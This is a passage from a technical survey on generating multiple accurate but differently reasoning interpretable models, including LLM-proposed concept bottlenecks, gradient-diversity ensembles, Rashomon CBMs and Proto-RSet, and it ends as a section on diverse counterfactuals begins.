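The conditions of both tests favoured the method. The researchers predicted both the concepts and the label with logistic regression, which can easily represent a line between clusters or a threshold on one measurement. They also constructed the hospital labels from the five concepts, whereas there is no list of true concepts for a real outcome such as death or readmission. No expert took part in either test. An image network would be much harder to sample, because the sampler would have to explore millions of parameters.

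### Proposing concepts in words

A concept sampled by this method is a column of weights that somebody still has to interpret. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, in which each concept is instead a question such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" A language model answers the question for every input, usually with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the answers to a fixed number $K$ of questions.

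Nobody can list every possible question in advance, so BC-LLM searches for better ones by revising its set one concept at a time:

1. The program removes one concept and randomly selects half of the data.
2. Using this half, it finds out which short phrases, such as "chronic kidney disease", help predict the label beyond what the remaining concepts already contribute. A language model extracted these phrases from the inputs beforehand.
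3. The language model reads the most useful phrases and proposes about ten replacement concepts, with a probability for each.
4. The language model answers the new questions for every input, and the program uses the other half of the data to decide whether to accept a replacement.

Feng and colleagues give the language model part of the data and keep the rest to check the concepts it proposes. If the model were given no data, it would propose many irrelevant concepts, and the program would waste time rejecting them. It might propose better concepts if it were given all the data, but no fresh data would remain to check them.

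The decision follows the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard way to make a random search visit each option in proportion to its posterior probability. Let $c$ be the current set and $c'$ the set with the replacement. The program accepts $c'$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(c' \mid y)\, Q(c)}{p(c \mid y)\, Q(c')}\right\},$$

where $Q$ is the probability that the language model proposes the concept in question. Dividing by $Q(c')$ stops a concept from gaining an advantage just because the model suggests it often. Now write $y_S$ for the labels in the first half of the data and $y_R$ for those in the second. The posterior probability of a set is proportional to $p(y_R \mid y_S, c)\, p(c \mid y_S)$. If the language model proposes concepts in proportion to $p(c \mid y_S)$, this factor cancels against $Q$, which leaves

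$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y_R \mid y_S, c')}{p(y_R \mid y_S, c)}\right\}.$$

The program therefore only has to compare how well the two sets predict the labels that the language model has not seen.

Suppose that the current set includes "hypertension", the candidate is "lives alone", and the second half of the data consists of four patients. For simplicity, this example keeps the regression weights fixed, although BC-LLM averages over them. With "hypertension", the model gives the patients' actual outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.06. With "lives alone", the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.03. The ratio is 0.5, so the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if the number is below 0.5. If it draws 0.3, "lives alone" replaces "hypertension", even though it predicts less well. A later proposal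 to switch back would have a ratio of 2, and the program would always accept it. Accepting some worse sets lets the search collect alternatives instead of only moving towards the best set.

In practice, the language model proposes several candidates at once. The program picks one at random, giving better candidates a higher chance, and adjusts the acceptance ratio to account for this selection. Proposing several candidates at once saves queries because the language model can answer all the new questions about an input together.

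### How well the proposed concepts work

Feng and colleagues divided the CUB bird photographs into 37 families and trained a model to tell apart the species in each. They didn't tell the language model, GPT-4o-mini, that the labels were bird species. BC-LLM reached an average accuracy of 0.680 (95% confidence interval 0.614 to 0.747), compared with 0.664 (0.613 to 0.716) for ResNet50, an ordinary image network. The intervals overlap too much to show that BC-LLM is more accurate. ResNet50 was also a fairly weak baseline, because the researchers retrained only its last layer on these small sets of photographs. It is safer to conclude that a model with four to ten readable concepts can come close to the accuracy of a network without any.

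A model that used CUB's human-made attributes reached an accuracy of 0.658, and one whose concepts the language model chose in a single round reached 0.640. Their intervals also overlap with BC-LLM's. With Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of GPT-4o-mini, BC-LLM's accuracy fell only slightly, to 0.665, while that of single-round selection fell to 0.583.

To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, the researchers took clinical notes from the MIMIC-IV database and generated artificial outcomes from five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. BC-LLM recovered these concepts better than the other methods. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcomes as well as a model given the five true concepts.

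The last experiment used real outcomes. A hospital's existing model predicted whether patients with heart failure would be readmitted, using laboratory values and similar data. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning it gave a readmitted patient a higher risk than one who was not readmitted 60% of the time. BC-LLM added four concepts from the clinical notes of 1,000 patients and raised the AUC to 0.64 on 500 others, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.70.

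Four clinicians then rated concepts and features for their relevance to readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while every other method averaged 2.1 or less. Some concepts also suggested actions the hospital could take, such as scheduling follow-up appointments. These results are encouraging, but there were only four raters, and readmission may not depend on a concept they consider relevant. The clinicians also rated concepts one by one, so the study doesn't test whether they could choose well between complete sets.

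### More data can remove the alternatives

Feng and colleagues prove that BC-LLM eventually finds the best concepts even if the language model's expectations are poor. They measure the quality of a set by the best average log-probability that it can give to the true labels:

$$L(c) = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(Y \mid X, w, c)\bigr],$$

where $w$ stands for the regression weights. As the amount of data grows, the share of time that a very long run spends on the set with the highest $L$ approaches 100%.

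The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the language model always has at least some minimum chance of proposing a missing concept from the best set, and that no concept in a set is redundant given the others. Most important here, it assumes that there is a single best set, apart from the order of its concepts, and that this set is better than every other by a fixed margin. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where two sets are equally good. Its practical use is also limited because it describes very long runs, and the researchers made only five passes through the concepts.

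Where the theorem does apply, it implies that the program will rarely sample slightly worse alternatives when there are many held-out labels. Suppose that a candidate set gives each held-out label 1% less probability, on average, than the current set. With four held-out patients, the program accepts the candidate 96% of the time ($0.99^4$). With 500, it accepts less than 1% of the time ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$). An expert might regard the two sets as equally accurate, and a Rashomon set with a reasonable tolerance would include both, but with 500 patients the posterior almost excludes the candidate. This also affects Brown and colleagues' method, because its accuracy threshold only filters the models that the sampler has already found.

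Changing one concept at a time can also keep the search from reaching other good sets. Suppose concepts $a$ and $b$ predict the label well together, as do $c$ and $d$, but mixed pairs such as $a$ and $d$ predict it badly. To get from the first pair to the second, BC-LLM has to pass through a bad pair, which it will almost never accept when there is a lot of data. Starting the search from several different sets would help.

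*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) avoids the second problem by replacing the whole explanation at once. It keeps ten written hypotheses, each a complete rule such as "the label is 1 if the sum of the digits is even". A language model reads a hypothesis's errors on a batch of examples and proposes a revision, which the program accepts or rejects based on how well the revision predicts the same batch. Unlike BC-LLM, the method doesn't hold back data for this decision. It also leaves out the terms for how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand and how likely the language model was to propose it, so Zhang and colleagues describe the result as close to the posterior but not exact.

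Even this approximate check helped. On the digit-sum task, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 75.0% when the program accepted every revision. But a second version of the method, which replaces weak hypotheses with revised copies of strong ones, can lose variety. On the three tasks where this version reached 100% accuracy, all ten hypotheses gave the same answer for every test example. This agreement suits a user who wants good predictions, but it leaves an expert with little to choose between unless the hypotheses reach those answers for different reasons. All the tasks were small and artificial.

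### Different concepts or different words?

A sample of written concepts can look more varied than it is. If BC-LLM replaces "Does the patient smoke?" with "Is the patient a smoker?", the answers stay the same, so the acceptance ratio is 1 and BC-LLM always accepts the change. It can therefore keep switching between rewordings while rejecting concepts that would give the expert a real alternative.

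Feng and colleagues found that BC-LLM returned many practically indistinguishable versions of the smoking concept for the clinical notes. They consider this desirable, because the data do not favour one version over another. That is reasonable for estimating uncertainty but a problem for offering a choice, since an expert who rejects smoking as an explanation gains nothing from a second wording. The instructions to the language model forbid candidates that nearly duplicate a concept already in the set, but two different sets can still contain the same concept in different words.

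In the readmission model, some of the sampled concepts are near-synonyms and others are clinically distinct. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sampled sets and "substance dependence" in 6%, though they are nearly the same concept. "Hypertension" appeared in 47% and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%, and a clinician would treat these as different. The percentages don't show which concepts occurred together, so they can't be used to count the distinct explanations in the sample. Neighbouring samples also differ by at most one concept, because each update replaces no more than one.

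Removing the rewordings requires a test for when two concepts are the same. To count how many true concepts BC-LLM had recovered, Feng and colleagues treated two concepts as a match if the correlation between their answers was above 0.5 or below -0.5. When they checked the matches by hand, the concepts were always closely related. However, it would be risky to use this as a general rule for removing duplicates. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, "stripes" and "jungle" agreed on 95, which gives a correlation of about 0.9 if each is present in half of them. The rule would merge the two concepts, although the difference between them is what an expert would want to know about.

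Comparing meanings avoids this mistake. One of the selection methods in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) represents each concept's text as a vector and picks concepts whose vectors point in very different directions. "Stripes" and "jungle" would then stay separate, while two phrases for smoking should end up close together. Comparing only text can lead to the opposite mistake, because two differently worded questions may get the same answers for every patient. Using both comparisons would be more informative. Concepts that agree in meaning and in their answers are probably rewordings, while concepts that differ in meaning but predict the label equally well are candidates for a real alternative.

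The number of times a concept appears is also a poor guide to how strongly the data support it. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) studied a related method in which a language model writes statistical programs, which are then weighted by how well they explain the data. Two programs that described the same model received weights that differed by a factor of 1.9 on a standard dataset and 8.9 on a larger artificial one, only because they were written differently. Xu also found that statistical tests for equivalent programs can merge programs that really differ. It was safer to generate the rewritten versions deliberately and verify that each one is equivalent.

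BC-LLM averages the predictions of its sampled sets and doesn't select a few to show to an expert. Brown and colleagues' greedy rule could select them, provided the distance between sets ignores the wording and order of the concepts.

### Explanations written as rules

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) also uses language models to generate many explanations, but each one is a short list of rules about the columns of a table. One such rule is that a high bank balance makes a customer more likely to leave if the customer joined recently. The rules relate existing features to the outcome and do not define new concepts. They resemble concept-based explanations only when the columns already describe properties that people can name.

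Li defines the set of acceptable explanations as

$$\{E : d(E, E_S) \le \theta \;\text{ and }\; f_E \in \mathcal{R}(\theta)\},$$

where $E_S$ is the true explanation, $d$ measures the distance between explanations, $f_E$ is the model that uses explanation $E$, and $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ is the Rashomon set with tolerance $\theta$. The second condition only requires similar accuracy. The first is much stricter. If $d$ behaves like an ordinary distance, two explanations that each lie within $\theta$ of the truth lie within $2\theta$ of each other. With a small tolerance, an explanation based on stripes and one based on the jungle could not both belong to the set, however accurate they were. On real data, nobody knows $E_S$, so the first condition can't be checked directly.

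The method, RashomonLLM, runs three language-model agents in a loop. One writes the rules, another uses them to predict outcomes, and the third studies the errors and rewrites the rules. To get different explanations, Li starts separate runs from paraphrased instructions and hides a random 20% of the features in each round. Hiding features is more promising because it can force the rules to rely on other features, whereas paraphrasing the instructions may only change how the rules are worded. Li also proves that the runs together recover the whole set of acceptable explanations, but the proof assumes most of this result, namely that some run comes arbitrarily close to each acceptable explanation.

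On data from a live-streaming platform, using 50 explanations instead of one raised the accuracy of predicting whether a user would click from 75.5% to 77.1%. Using 100 did not raise it further. When Li replaced the explanations with irrelevant text of the same length, accuracy was 71.1%, so the explanations contained useful information.

RashomonLLM then merges the set into a single explanation by majority vote, keeping only the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations. A claim found in 40% of them is dropped, even if those explanations predict just as well as the rest. An expert who wanted alternatives would need to see the explanations before they are merged.

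## How can several accurate networks be made to reason differently?

Sampling methods gather models first and then look for differences among them. This suits logistic regression, but an image network has too many parameters to sample well. Researchers have therefore trained several networks with an added loss term that grows when two of them work alike. The way this term measures similarity matters a lot, because two networks can have different weights, or respond to different pixels, and still rely on the same evidence.

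### Penalising similar gradients

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) describes an early method that trains models one at a time. The method uses a model's input gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each input feature changes very slightly. After training a first model, the method trains a second with a penalty for relying on the features that mattered to the first, then a third, and so on. On two datasets that contained misleading features, one or two repetitions produced a model that no longer depended on them, although nobody had specified which features were misleading.

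The method fails if the first model relies a little on every useful feature, because the second then has none left to use. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, found that ordinary training tends to produce such models. They built a dataset with eight features in which any of four rules, each using its own two features, gave the right label. Logistic regression reached 99% on the training data, but on wider data, where the four rules no longer agreed, it matched them only 49 to 75% of the time. A decision tree did about as badly, so both models had blended the four rules into one, even though such models are usually considered interpretable.

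Their solution is to train all $M$ models together and minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(f_m) + \lambda \sum_{a<b} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos^2\bigl(\nabla f_a(x), \nabla f_b(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first sum is the models' ordinary loss. The second compares the gradients of every pair of models using the squared cosine, which is 0 if the gradients are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. When they are at right angles, the change that raises one model's score fastest leaves the other's unchanged. In the earlier stripes-and-jungle example, a model that uses only stripes has the gradient (1, 0) and one that uses only the jungle has (0, 1), so the penalty for this pair is 0. If the stripes model is instead paired with a model with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the penalty is about 0.52, even though the two make the same predictions from yes-or-no concepts. Four networks trained with this loss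 closely recovered the four rules.

Comparing networks by their gradients is harder with images. Some pixels in a set of handwritten digits never change, and a network can have a very large gradient for them without any effect on its predictions. Two networks can therefore have gradients at right angles but classify the digits in the same way. Two networks can also use alternating pixels, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and still respond to the same object. Ross and colleagues therefore suggest compressing each image into a few numbers and comparing gradients with respect to those. They tried this on pictures of simple shapes, where the shape's size, horizontal position and vertical position each matched the label equally well. Three networks trained together separated the two positions almost perfectly, but separated size less well because the compressed numbers mixed it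 with position.

A follow-up paper, *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019), compared the gradient penalty with simpler ways of getting variety, using small networks trained on five standard datasets. Restarting from new random weights barely helped, since the average squared cosine between gradients was at least 0.8 on every dataset. New starting weights alone did change the feature rankings of the driving models described earlier, so their effect depends on the models and the data. Rewarding networks for different predictions on the training data also worked badly. When each training example has one right answer, two networks can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and in a simple two-dimensional test a strong reward reduced one network to guessing.

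The gradient penalty made the most difference when the test data were unlike the training data. The researchers trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and tested on the rest. On radar readings, the AUC was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.87 with random restarts. On mushrooms, it was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.92 with random restarts. On the other three datasets, the two methods performed about equally.

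Perpendicular gradients can also be the wrong goal. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) shows that classifiers based on independent properties need not have them. Suppose one input measures stripes plus jungle and a second measures only jungle. Stripes are then the first input minus the second, so a model that relies only on stripes has the gradient (1, −1), and one that relies only on jungle has (0, 1). The squared cosine between these gradients is 0.5, so the penalty would push training away from the two rules an expert would want to see.

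### Ten networks on one backbone

A concept bottleneck is a better place to compare networks than the pixels, because every number in it has a name and a label it should match. The ten networks that Feng, Zhang and colleagues tested on tigers came from Rashomon CBMs, a method built on this idea.

All ten networks share a backbone, a vision transformer that has already learned from a large collection of images, and training leaves its weights frozen. Each network has its own linear concept predictor, its own linear label predictor and a set of small adapters inside the backbone. Where the frozen backbone would multiply by a weight matrix $W$, network $m$ multiplies by

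$$W + s\,B_m A_m,$$

where $s$ is a constant, $B_m$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A_m$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 384 rows and columns, it contains 147,456 numbers, while adapters of rank 8 need only 6,144. The method is known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). On AwA2, the ten networks together have 2.7 million trainable parameters, compared with 217 million for ten networks without adapters.

In outline, training minimises

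$$\max_{m}\Bigl[L_Y^{(m)} + \lambda L_C^{(m)}\Bigr] + \alpha\,\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a<b}\cos\bigl(\hat c^{(a)}, \hat c^{(b)}\bigr).$$

The bracket is the usual CBM loss, which is the label loss plus the weighted concept loss. The first term takes the largest of these losses among the networks. If three networks have losses of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.50, the first term is 0.50, and improving either of the better two does not lower it. With an average, training could make one network less accurate to increase variety. In the second term, $\hat c^{(a)}$ is the list of concept values that network $a$ outputs for an image, and the loss falls as these lists become less similar. The weight $\alpha$ starts high and declines as training settles.

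This loss links the networks, so the program can't simply train them one after another. Training normally requires the activations of every layer, because the program uses them to calculate how each weight should change. Keeping them for ten networks takes a lot of memory. Rashomon CBMs avoid this by handling one network at a time:

1. The program runs each network on the images, keeps its concept values and label scores, and discards the activations.
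2. It calculates the loss from the values it has kept. On AwA2, there are only 85 concept values per image and network.
3. It returns to each network in turn, recomputes the activations, works out the changes to the weights, and discards the activations again.

On AwA2, this procedure and the adapters together reduced peak memory from 37.09 to 2.81 gigabytes (the paper's first version, from November 2025, gave 2.88). Most of the saving comes from recomputing the activations, which alone reduced peak memory to 4.66 gigabytes, while the adapters alone reduced it only to 25.54.

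The comparison somewhat overstates the memory saving. The 37.09 gigabytes are for ten networks in memory at once, but networks trained from separate seeds have no shared loss, so they can be trained one at a time, each using roughly a tenth of that. The saving does apply when networks are trained jointly, which a diversity term of this kind requires. Networks with adapters also learn more slowly. On AwA2 they needed 176 passes through the data, compared with 34 for the separate seeds. Multiplying by the time per pass gives about 41 hours instead of 8. Training took about seven times as long on CUB and six times as long on CIFAR-10.

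### How much the networks differ

The researchers trained ten networks with each method and kept those in the Rashomon set, meaning those whose label error and concept error on validation data added up to at most 0.03 more than those of the best network from a separate seed. They describe this as about 1.5 percentage points on each, but because the limit applies to the sum, a network could also be three points worse on labels and no worse on concepts.

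They then took each qualifying network's ten most important concepts by Shapley value and counted the distinct concepts across the group.

| Method | AwA2 | CIFAR-10 | CUB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashomon CBMs | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 |
| Separate seeds | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 |
| Separate label predictors, one shared concept predictor | 33 | 19 | None qualified | None qualified |
| Dropout (one trained network with different parts switched off) | 19 | 14 | None qualified | None qualified |

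Training with separate seeds comes second everywhere, and on CUB it is not far behind. The count also depends on how many networks qualified, since a smaller group has fewer chances to add a concept. On CelebA the count can't distinguish between the methods that had a qualifying network, because the setup had six concepts and all of those methods scored six.

The most demanding comparison, which appears only in the first version of the paper, is with x2c, a method that jointly trains ten complete networks for diversity with nothing shared between them. On AwA2, Rashomon CBMs had higher task accuracy than x2c, 0.962 against 0.926. But the x2c networks differed more in their use of concepts, with a SHAP similarity (how alike two networks' Shapley values are) of 0.156 against 0.205. The shared backbone in Rashomon CBMs may therefore limit how different the networks can become. The comparison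 can't settle this, because variety is easier to get when accuracy is allowed to drop, and x2c's accuracy was a considerable 3.6 points lower. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal accuracy.

Adding networks eventually stops helping. When the researchers increased the number from 10 to 30 on CIFAR-10, the losses rose slightly and the networks' use of concepts became more alike. A user may need only a small group anyway. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) propose that a sampler should generally meet two requirements. It should return a small subset of valid models whose explanations differ, and it should accept any reference model and any loss. Rashomon CBMs don't meet the second requirement because they need concept labels and a backbone that can take adapters.

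The individual explanations differ. To recognise a beaver, one network relied almost entirely on the absence of concepts such as stripes and desert. Another gave positive weight to chewing teeth and small size. A third included "jungle", which the researchers marked as spurious. One network's explanation for deer also gave "jungle" a large weight, and a user who objected could switch to another network that gave it less.

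### Different detectors or different weights?

If ten networks share one concept predictor and differ only in their label predictors, a fault in detecting "stripes" affects all ten. The user can choose how much weight stripes get, but every network relies on the same prediction of whether stripes are present. The researchers say that Rashomon CBMs avoid this problem because each network's adapters change how it processes the image, but their evidence supports a weaker claim.

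Two networks might both output positive numbers when a concept is present and negative numbers when it is absent. For a tiger, network A outputs 4 for "stripes" and 1 for "orange", while network B outputs 1 for "stripes" and 4 for "orange". Both use the same label predictor, which adds the two values and outputs "tiger" if the sum is above zero. Both networks mark both concepts as present, but the cosine similarity between their concept values is only 0.47, and they respond differently to an intervention. Reversing the sign of "stripes" changes A's sum from 5 to −3, so A no longer outputs "tiger", while B still does because its sum falls only to 3.

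The tiger test described earlier worked this way. It is good evidence that the networks rely on concepts differently, but it doesn't show that they detect different things, because a network can fail the test just by having large values for the reversed concepts.

The concept labels limit how differently the networks can detect concepts. All ten networks learn from the same labels, and their concept accuracy stayed close to that of the other methods. If two networks each get 95% of the concepts right, their yes-or-no answers can differ on at most 10%. Much of the measured diversity must therefore lie in the size of the values. For photographs of bobcats and leopards, the average cosine between networks was 0.16, compared with 0.85 for separate seeds. That is far more variation than so few disagreements would be likely to produce. If the label predictors received only yes-or-no values, a good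 part of the difference might disappear, and A and B would become the same model.

The size of a value may still reflect something real, such as a network responding strongly to fur pattern and weakly to colour, but it could also carry hidden information about the label. On AwA2, the diverse networks leaked slightly less on two measures of leakage than networks trained with adapters but without the diversity term. The measure of extra label information averaged 0.157 for the diverse networks and 0.184 for the others. Hidden label information is therefore an unlikely source of the variety, at least on that dataset.

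To locate the differences, the researchers compared the main directions of the adapted weight matrices, layer by layer. The directions were similar in the early layers and diverged in the deeper ones. On three of the datasets, they diverged more than they did for networks trained from separate seeds. The researchers conclude that the networks share simple visual features but combine these features into concepts differently. That is plausible, but the comparison shows only where the weights differ, and weights can differ without changing what a network computes.

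Editing the photographs would directly test whether a network detects a concept. If someone recoloured a tiger grey, the value for "orange" should fall in some networks but might not in others. AwA2 assigns concept labels to whole classes, so a network can score well on "orange" just by recognising a tiger.

### Putting the disagreement to use

The revised version of the paper adds three uses for a group of such networks. One is to pick the network that does best on a second criterion. On CelebA, the researchers measured how often each network correctly recognised wavy hair in young people and in others. Across ten networks of similar accuracy, the gap between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. The researchers say that choosing the fairest network doesn't reduce accuracy. But the smallest of ten measured gaps is probably a little smaller than that network's true gap,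 so the choice needs checking on new photographs. The researchers also warn that a developer could pick whichever network looks best for the purpose, and they recommend fixing the criterion in advance.

The second use is telling apart similar-looking classes, such as the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Rashomon CBMs classified 81.3% of the grosbeaks and 92.0% of the buntings correctly, compared with 72.7% and 88.7% for models trained from separate seeds. CUB has only about 59 photographs per species, so a gain of a few points means very few additional photographs were classified correctly.

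The third is deciding when to ask a person. If too few networks agree on a label, the system asks an expert whether a particular concept is present, then gives more weight to the networks that were right about it:

$$w_m \propto \exp\bigl(-L_C^{(m)}\bigr),$$

where $L_C^{(m)}$ is network $m$'s loss on the concepts the expert has confirmed. Suppose that six networks say "tiger" and four say "leopard", and the system requires 80% agreement. The expert confirms that stripes are present. The six had given stripes a probability of 0.9 and the four a probability of 0.2. With the usual logarithmic loss, each network's weight is proportional to its probability, so "tiger" now has $6 \times 0.9 = 5.4$ out of a total of 6.2, or 87%, and the system accepts it. If agreement were still too low, it would ask about another concept until it had used up its allowance of questions, and then decline to answer.

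Compared with a system based on the uncertainty of a single CBM, this system answered more often, needed fewer questions, and was right more often when it answered, both on beavers and on dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the networks detect different concepts or only weight them differently, as long as they make different mistakes.

### An ellipsoid of good models

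Proto-RSet takes the opposite approach to Rashomon CBMs. It fixes the parts of a prototype network that detect patterns and varies only how the last layer weights those patterns. Donnelly and colleagues can therefore describe all the good models with one formula instead of training them one by one.

Finding the last layer's weights is a logistic regression with a single lowest loss. Let $w$ be the list of weights, $\ell(w)$ the training loss, and $w^*$ the weights with the lowest loss. Near that point, a quadratic approximates the loss:

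$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \nabla \ell(w^*)^{\top}(w - w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H (w - w^*).$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. At the lowest point the slope $\nabla \ell(w^*)$ is zero, so the middle term drops out. A model is good enough if its loss is at most $\theta$, and putting the approximation into that condition gives

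$$(w - w^*)^{\top} H (w - w^*) \le 2\bigl(\theta - \ell(w^*)\bigr).$$

This is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in a space with one dimension per weight. It is longest in the directions where changing the weights raises the loss least. In most of their experiments, the researchers set $\theta$ to 1.1 times the lowest loss.

The Hessian can be enormous. With ten prototypes for each of 200 classes, and a weight from every prototype to every class, the last layer has 400,000 weights and the Hessian has 160 billion entries, which take up 0.64 terabytes at four bytes each. The researchers let each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and four million entries, or 16 megabytes. Their own figures of 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes are eight times as large and appear to be in bits rather than bytes. The restriction also makes the explanations simpler, because no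 prototype can count as evidence against another class.

### Sampling and removing prototypes

To draw a model from the ellipsoid, the program picks a random direction $d$ and a random number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and moves from the best weights to $w^* + \tau d$, with

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\,(\theta - \ell(w^*))}{d^{\top} H d}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the permitted rise in loss that the new model uses up. As an invented example, take two similar prototypes of a tiger's flank, with

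$$w^* = (2, 2), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.09 \\ 0.09 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \ell(w^*) = 0.50, \qquad \theta = 0.55.$$

In the direction (1, −1), which moves weight from the second prototype to the first, $d^{\top}Hd$ is 0.02. If $\kappa$ is 0.8, then $\tau$ is 2 and the new weights are (4, 0), so the model does not use the second prototype. In the direction (1, 1), which increases both weights, $d^{\top}Hd$ is 0.38, and the same $\kappa$ gives a $\tau$ of only 0.46. With hundreds of prototypes, nearly every random direction includes some changes that raise the loss sharply, so random samples probably stay closer to the original model than they could along the ellipsoid's longest directions.

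A user who objects to a prototype can remove it directly instead of sampling models until one happens to lack it. Removing it means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the ellipsoid to its intersection with a plane. That intersection is itself an ellipsoid, so the user can remove further prototypes in the same way. In the example, setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second at 2 would raise the loss by 0.20, four times the permitted 0.05. The lowest-loss model without the first prototype raises the second weight to 3.8 to compensate, and its loss rises by only 0.038. In the real prototype network described earlier, another prototype's weight roughly doubled for the same reason.

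If the two prototypes had less in common, the second couldn't compensate for removing the first. With 0.05 in place of 0.09 in the Hessian, removing the prototype would raise the loss by at least 0.15. The plane would not intersect the ellipsoid, and the program would report that the prototype can't be removed. A user can also require a minimum weight for a prototype. The resulting set is no longer an ellipsoid, so the program handles such requirements after the removals, by solving a separate optimisation problem.

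Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each. Once they had a prototype network, computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. Each removal took a few seconds at most, and accuracy held steady. Accuracy also held steady when they deleted the prototypes and re-optimised the remaining weights, so the ellipsoid helps more by providing speed and the warning than by improving accuracy. The guarantee covers only the training loss, and only as far as the quadratic approximates that loss well.

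### Two trials of editing

To plant an error for a test with users, the researchers added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They then trained a prototype network, which learned to rely on the squares. Recruits from the crowdsourcing site Prolific had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers excluded 20 who had found too few of these prototypes or had removed too many from photographs without squares.

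The remaining 31 participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes. The researchers repeated each person's removals with other methods, including ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network with a penalty on the rejected prototypes.

| Method | Average computation, in minutes | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
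| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights set to zero, last layer retrained | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet is much faster than ProtoPDebug and more predictable, since ProtoPDebug's effect on accuracy varied widely. It is also about six minutes faster than retraining only the last layer, with the same accuracy. But retraining can bring rejected prototypes back, because its penalty only discourages them. ProtoPDebug had the same problem. For one user who had found all the planted errors, 21 prototypes in the ProtoPDebug model still focused on squares, compared with 7 in the Proto-RSet model, all of which the user had overlooked.

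The study is less convincing about the people than about the software. The researchers had counted 27 prototypes that clearly depended on the squares, so the average participant removed three times as many as necessary. The network stayed accurate anyway, which shows how redundant it was. The task took 33.6 minutes on average, mostly spent looking at pictures, which faster computation can't shorten. The participants also knew what the error looked like, whereas an expert inspecting a real network has to notice it first.

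The second trial used images of skin lesions. The researchers judged that 10 of a network's 21 prototypes either responded to the skin around the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, which left 12, and accuracy on test images rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet indicated that no good model could be built without the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

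The warning applies only to the network's existing prototypes, so it doesn't mean that the diagnosis depends on the skin around the lesion. After adding 25 new prototypes taken from random patches of the training images, the researchers could remove all ten original suspects and nine new prototypes that showed mainly background. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the original accuracy of 70.4%. The researchers judged the prototypes themselves, without a dermatologist, so the result shows that the network can reach the same accuracy without the removed prototypes, but not that the remaining ones are medically sound.

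Every model in the ellipsoid uses the same activations, so new weights can't repair a backbone that responds to the wrong thing. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* describes CBDebug, which retrains a CBM after an expert removes the unwanted concepts. Retraining is slower than Proto-RSet, which responds instantly, but it lets the model learn something new in place of what the expert rejected.

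## How do counterfactuals give several explanations of one prediction?

Rashomon CBMs and Proto-RSet offer alternative explanations by changing the model, whereas counterfactual methods keep the model and change the input.

Suppose a classifier labels a portrait of a serious, dark-haired woman "not smiling". The counterfactual question is what would have to be different in the photograph for the answer to be "smiling". The obvious answer is her mouth. But if most of the smiling people in the training photographs had blond hair or bangs, the classifier may rely on hair as well. In an invented example, it answers "smiling" when

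$$3 \times \text{smile} + 2 \times \text{blond hair} + 2 \times \text{bangs} > 1.5.$$

All three concepts are 0 in the portrait. Adding a smile raises the score to 3, and adding blond hair or bangs raises it to 2. Each change alone passes the threshold of 1.5, so there are three alternative counterfactuals. Combining changes would also work, but only one is needed. Someone who saw only the smile counterfactual would conclude that the classifier works as intended. If the threshold were 3.5, no single change would be enough, and each counterfactual would have to combine two.

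### DiCE and its determinant

The standard search, which Wachter and colleagues proposed, finds one counterfactual by balancing two goals: the prediction should change, and the input should change as little as possible. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended it to a whole set. Their method, DiCE, works on tables of features such as income and education. For an input $x$, it looks for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that minimise

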